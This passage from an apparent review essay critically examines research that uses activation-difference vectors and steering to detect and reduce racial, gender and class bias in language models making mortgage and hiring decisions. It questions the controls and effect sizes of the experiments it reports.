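Incomes and credit scores cancel out because both files in a pair share them. The vector contains whatever the model's representations of typically Black names have in common that its representations of typically white names lack.

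A model must represent the names Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington differently to address a letter to each person by name. A difference vector between the two representations therefore shows only that the model distinguishes the names.

Tripathy and Buckmann put more emphasis on the vector's growth. Its length rose from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race and suppresses it just before answering. But the vector was only about 1 percent of the size of the model's total activity at both layer 24, where it began to grow, and layer 46, where it peaked. Most of its growth between those layers therefore seems to reflect growth in total activity. The final drop may also reflect a change of scale rather than suppression, because the model's representations of the paired files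 became slightly less alike in the last layer.

The size of an internal difference is a poor guide to its importance. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) examined 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between that size and how well researchers could use the difference to change what the model did.

### Adding the difference to a file

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's activity while it processes a prompt:

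new activity = original activity + strength × difference vector

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging 100 and 40 for white-named files and 101 and 39.5 for Black-named ones. The difference vector is then (1, −0.5), about 1 percent as long as either average vector, as in Gemma. Steering a typical white-named file at a strength of 1 moves it to (101, 39.5), the average for Black-named files. At a strength of 40, it moves to (140, 20), far from both groups.

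The researchers took 100 pairs of files, in which the model had approved 32 white-named and 31 Black-named applicants. They then steered the 32 approved white-named files toward the average for Black-named files. At a strength of 40, steering in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials, while steering in early or late layers had little effect.

A strength of 40 adds about 40 percent of the model's normal activity at layer 24. The main audit is a better guide to the effect of a strength of 1, because changing the name moves the model's activity by the natural amount. The approval rate hardly changed in that audit.

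The researchers also took difference vectors from later layers and added them at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They interpret this as evidence that the later layers carry a stronger racial signal, but the later vector is much longer, so a lower strength can still change the activations by as much.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a tiny network to show how steering can mislead even at a strength of 1. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and any score above zero means A. Adding the average difference between the classes raised one class B input's score from 0 to 0.5, but the whole increase came from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. The changed decision therefore doesn't confirm that the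 vector captures how the network recognizes class A. When the researchers moved the altered activity back into the range of real class A inputs, the decision no longer changed. Gemma's reversals could have a similar cause, and the mortgage experiment doesn't rule it out.

### A reversed asymmetry in Qwen2.5

Steering Gemma in the opposite direction had much less effect. When the researchers pushed rejected Black-named files toward the white average, few became approvals. They call this an asymmetric bias that the model has learned to suppress in a particular direction.

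A simpler possibility is that approvals are easier to overturn than denials. Gemma rejected nearly three-quarters of all applicants, so a disruptive push in any direction might tend to produce a denial. Pushing rejected white-named files toward the Black average produced few approvals, which fits both explanations. The most useful check would be to push approved Black-named files toward the white average with equal force. If those also became denials, the asymmetry would have little to do with race. The paper's text describes its other comparisons as involving rejected files, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

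Qwen2.5-14B also treated the two groups equally, but its asymmetry was reversed. Steering was most effective at changing decisions about Black-named applicants, and it worked in later layers than in Gemma. Tripathy and Buckmann don't explain the reversal beyond calling the mechanism specific to each model.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of smaller and larger versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, offers one possible explanation. It argues that vectors supposed to represent a concept, such as correctness or social bias, often track which answer the model already prefers. In one Gemma model, a vector designed to favor correct answers favored whichever answer the model was already leaning toward, right or wrong. If mortgage decisions work similarly, which decisions change could depend on how the model was already leaning as well as on race. Nobody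 has tested this with loan applications.

Llama 3.1 8B also gave equal approvals and had a growing internal difference, but steering didn't reliably reverse its decisions. In the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one-half, so steering was disrupting the model's ability to give either answer.

### What the placebo test rules out

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test using pairs in which both names came from the same racial group. The difference vectors were much shorter, and adding them reversed far fewer approvals. This is good evidence that swapping one name for another at random doesn't produce the main result.

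The placebo test, which compares names from the same group, doesn't show that race is the cause. Differences between such names point in many directions and largely cancel out in the average. Anything that distinguishes typically Black names from typically white ones would therefore show up in the main test and mostly disappear in the placebo. That includes race, but also how rare the names are, how many tokens they contain and what social class they suggest. Comparing rare white names with common ones would be a more demanding placebo.

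The placebo pushes were also weaker, because multiplying a shorter vector by 40 changes the model's activity less. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the vector's direction from that of its length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) recommends setting each push as a share of the model's normal activity and checking that random vectors of the same size don't have the same effect. It also recommends choosing the layer and strength on one set of examples and measuring the effect on another. With these controls, steering still worked for concepts such as Paris, but an apparent tendency for larger models to be easier to steer disappeared. A mortgage experiment with the same controls could confirm part of the original result.

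### Using a vector to reduce a visible gap

Steering can also reduce a bias that already appears in a model's answers, as in the lending experiment by Cook and Kazinnik, where it cut racial differences in interest rates by 33 percent on average. To extract one race vector from their paired sentences, they used principal component analysis, which finds the main direction in which a set of measurements varies. These are their results when the prompt stated the applicant's race and gave full financial details:

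| Model | Average difference in rate before (basis points) | After | Profiles with different rates before (of 197) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 64 | 53 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 75 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 24 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 10 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 | 3.9 | 52 | 19 |

The average reduction here is about 45 percent. It was only about 22 percent when the prompt gave a university instead of a race.

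This is more relevant to ordinary lending than the Gemma experiment, because the models' rates were already unequal and the adjustment narrowed the gap. But the reductions are probably somewhat overstated, because Cook and Kazinnik tried 21 strengths for each model and kept the one that produced the smallest gap on the same 197 profiles they used to measure the reduction. One of the strengths was zero, so the reported gap could not have grown. Testing the chosen strengths on new applicants would be fairer, and repeating the procedure with random vectors would show how much of the improvement came from the race direction itself.

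The method also adjusts the files of only one racial group. A lender using it would have to know each applicant's race and process files differently because of it, despite the legal ban on considering race. The comparable method in résumé screening avoided this by moving every applicant to the same neutral position.

### Perceived competence and social class

Models may also form an internal estimate of how competent a person is. Fuentes and Mueller (August 2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for one in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They wrote a set of expert-sounding sentences ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and a set of beginner-sounding ones ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). They averaged each model's activity on each set and subtracted the beginner average from the expert average to get an "expertise vector". A user's expertise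 score is how far the model's activity lies along that vector's direction.

The models then answered 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, with a note on who was asking, such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm a developer". Fuentes and Mueller compared the expertise scores with the reading level of the answers. According to their main text, race and gender changed the expertise score but had little effect on reading level, while social class affected both. Users who said they were high-income generally got more complex answers than those who said they were low-income. This gap was absent before instruction tuning.

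The findings on race and gender are less certain than that summary suggests. According to the caption to the main results, there were no significant differences by race or gender. According to the text, internal signals differed between groups in a hiring test, but the appendix shows no significant differences in hiring rates or expertise scores. Where differences appeared, they didn't always follow stereotypes. For example, Gemma 2 9B gave relatively high expertise scores to low-income, Black and Hispanic users.

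The hiring test used 111 résumés for an IT job, with names suggesting Black or white men and women. Steering along the expertise vector changed how many candidates the models accepted:

| Model | Steered toward beginner | Not steered | Steered toward expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

A steering vector can change a model's decisions without showing how the model normally makes them. Steering Llama 3 8B toward "beginner" cut its acceptance rate by more than half. Without steering, however, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

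### What internal tests add

An internal test can be a useful early warning of bias when a company changes a model. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmless material and another on harmful material, blended the two copies in different proportions, and compared the resulting models with the original. They measured whether the internal representations of sentences about a group had moved closer to those of negative statements, such as "This person is unreliable". These shifts tracked changes in output bias in 15 of 18 settings, though the relationship was weak for Gemma. The test takes about three minutes and uses much less computing power than the output tests they used.

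But those output tests measured stereotypes and toxic or harmful text, so they don't show that the method can predict unfair loan decisions. Associations and decisions can differ, as they did with the Chilean surnames that Abdullah X tested. Jeliński and colleagues also stress that an internal difference isn't itself evidence of discrimination, and they propose their test as an addition to output tests.

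Matched pairs may also make hidden differences look clearer than they are in practice. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity separated artificial matched pairs perfectly. On realistic text, they scored between 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Internal tests can also miss information in a model. Tripathy and Buckmann searched Gemma with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate, often interpretable features. They found no feature for race, even though steering with the difference vector changed decisions. A lender that relied on such a search might wrongly conclude that the model had no information about race.

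Internal differences matter most directly when a company uses the model's representations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) notes that companies increasingly feed them into other systems for search, ranking and automated screening. Testing the representations then tests part of the product, because a bias in them can reach those systems without passing through the model's written answers.

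In other cases, an output test alone would detect the internal difference. Wang and colleagues found that post-training shifted the internal effects of race and gender in applicants' favor and gave disability the least favorable shift, much as it did in the models' hiring decisions.

Tripathy and Buckmann also report that prompts or fine-tuning can undo Gemma's equal treatment. This is a good reason to repeat an output test whenever the prompt or the model changes. It doesn't prove that the original model was biased, because any model that can read names could learn to treat them differently.

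They suggest that regulators could require developers to show that adding demographic difference vectors doesn't systematically change a model's decisions. The rule would need to limit the size of the added vectors, based on differences that real applications produce. Otherwise, a model could fail because of internal activity that no real application would cause.
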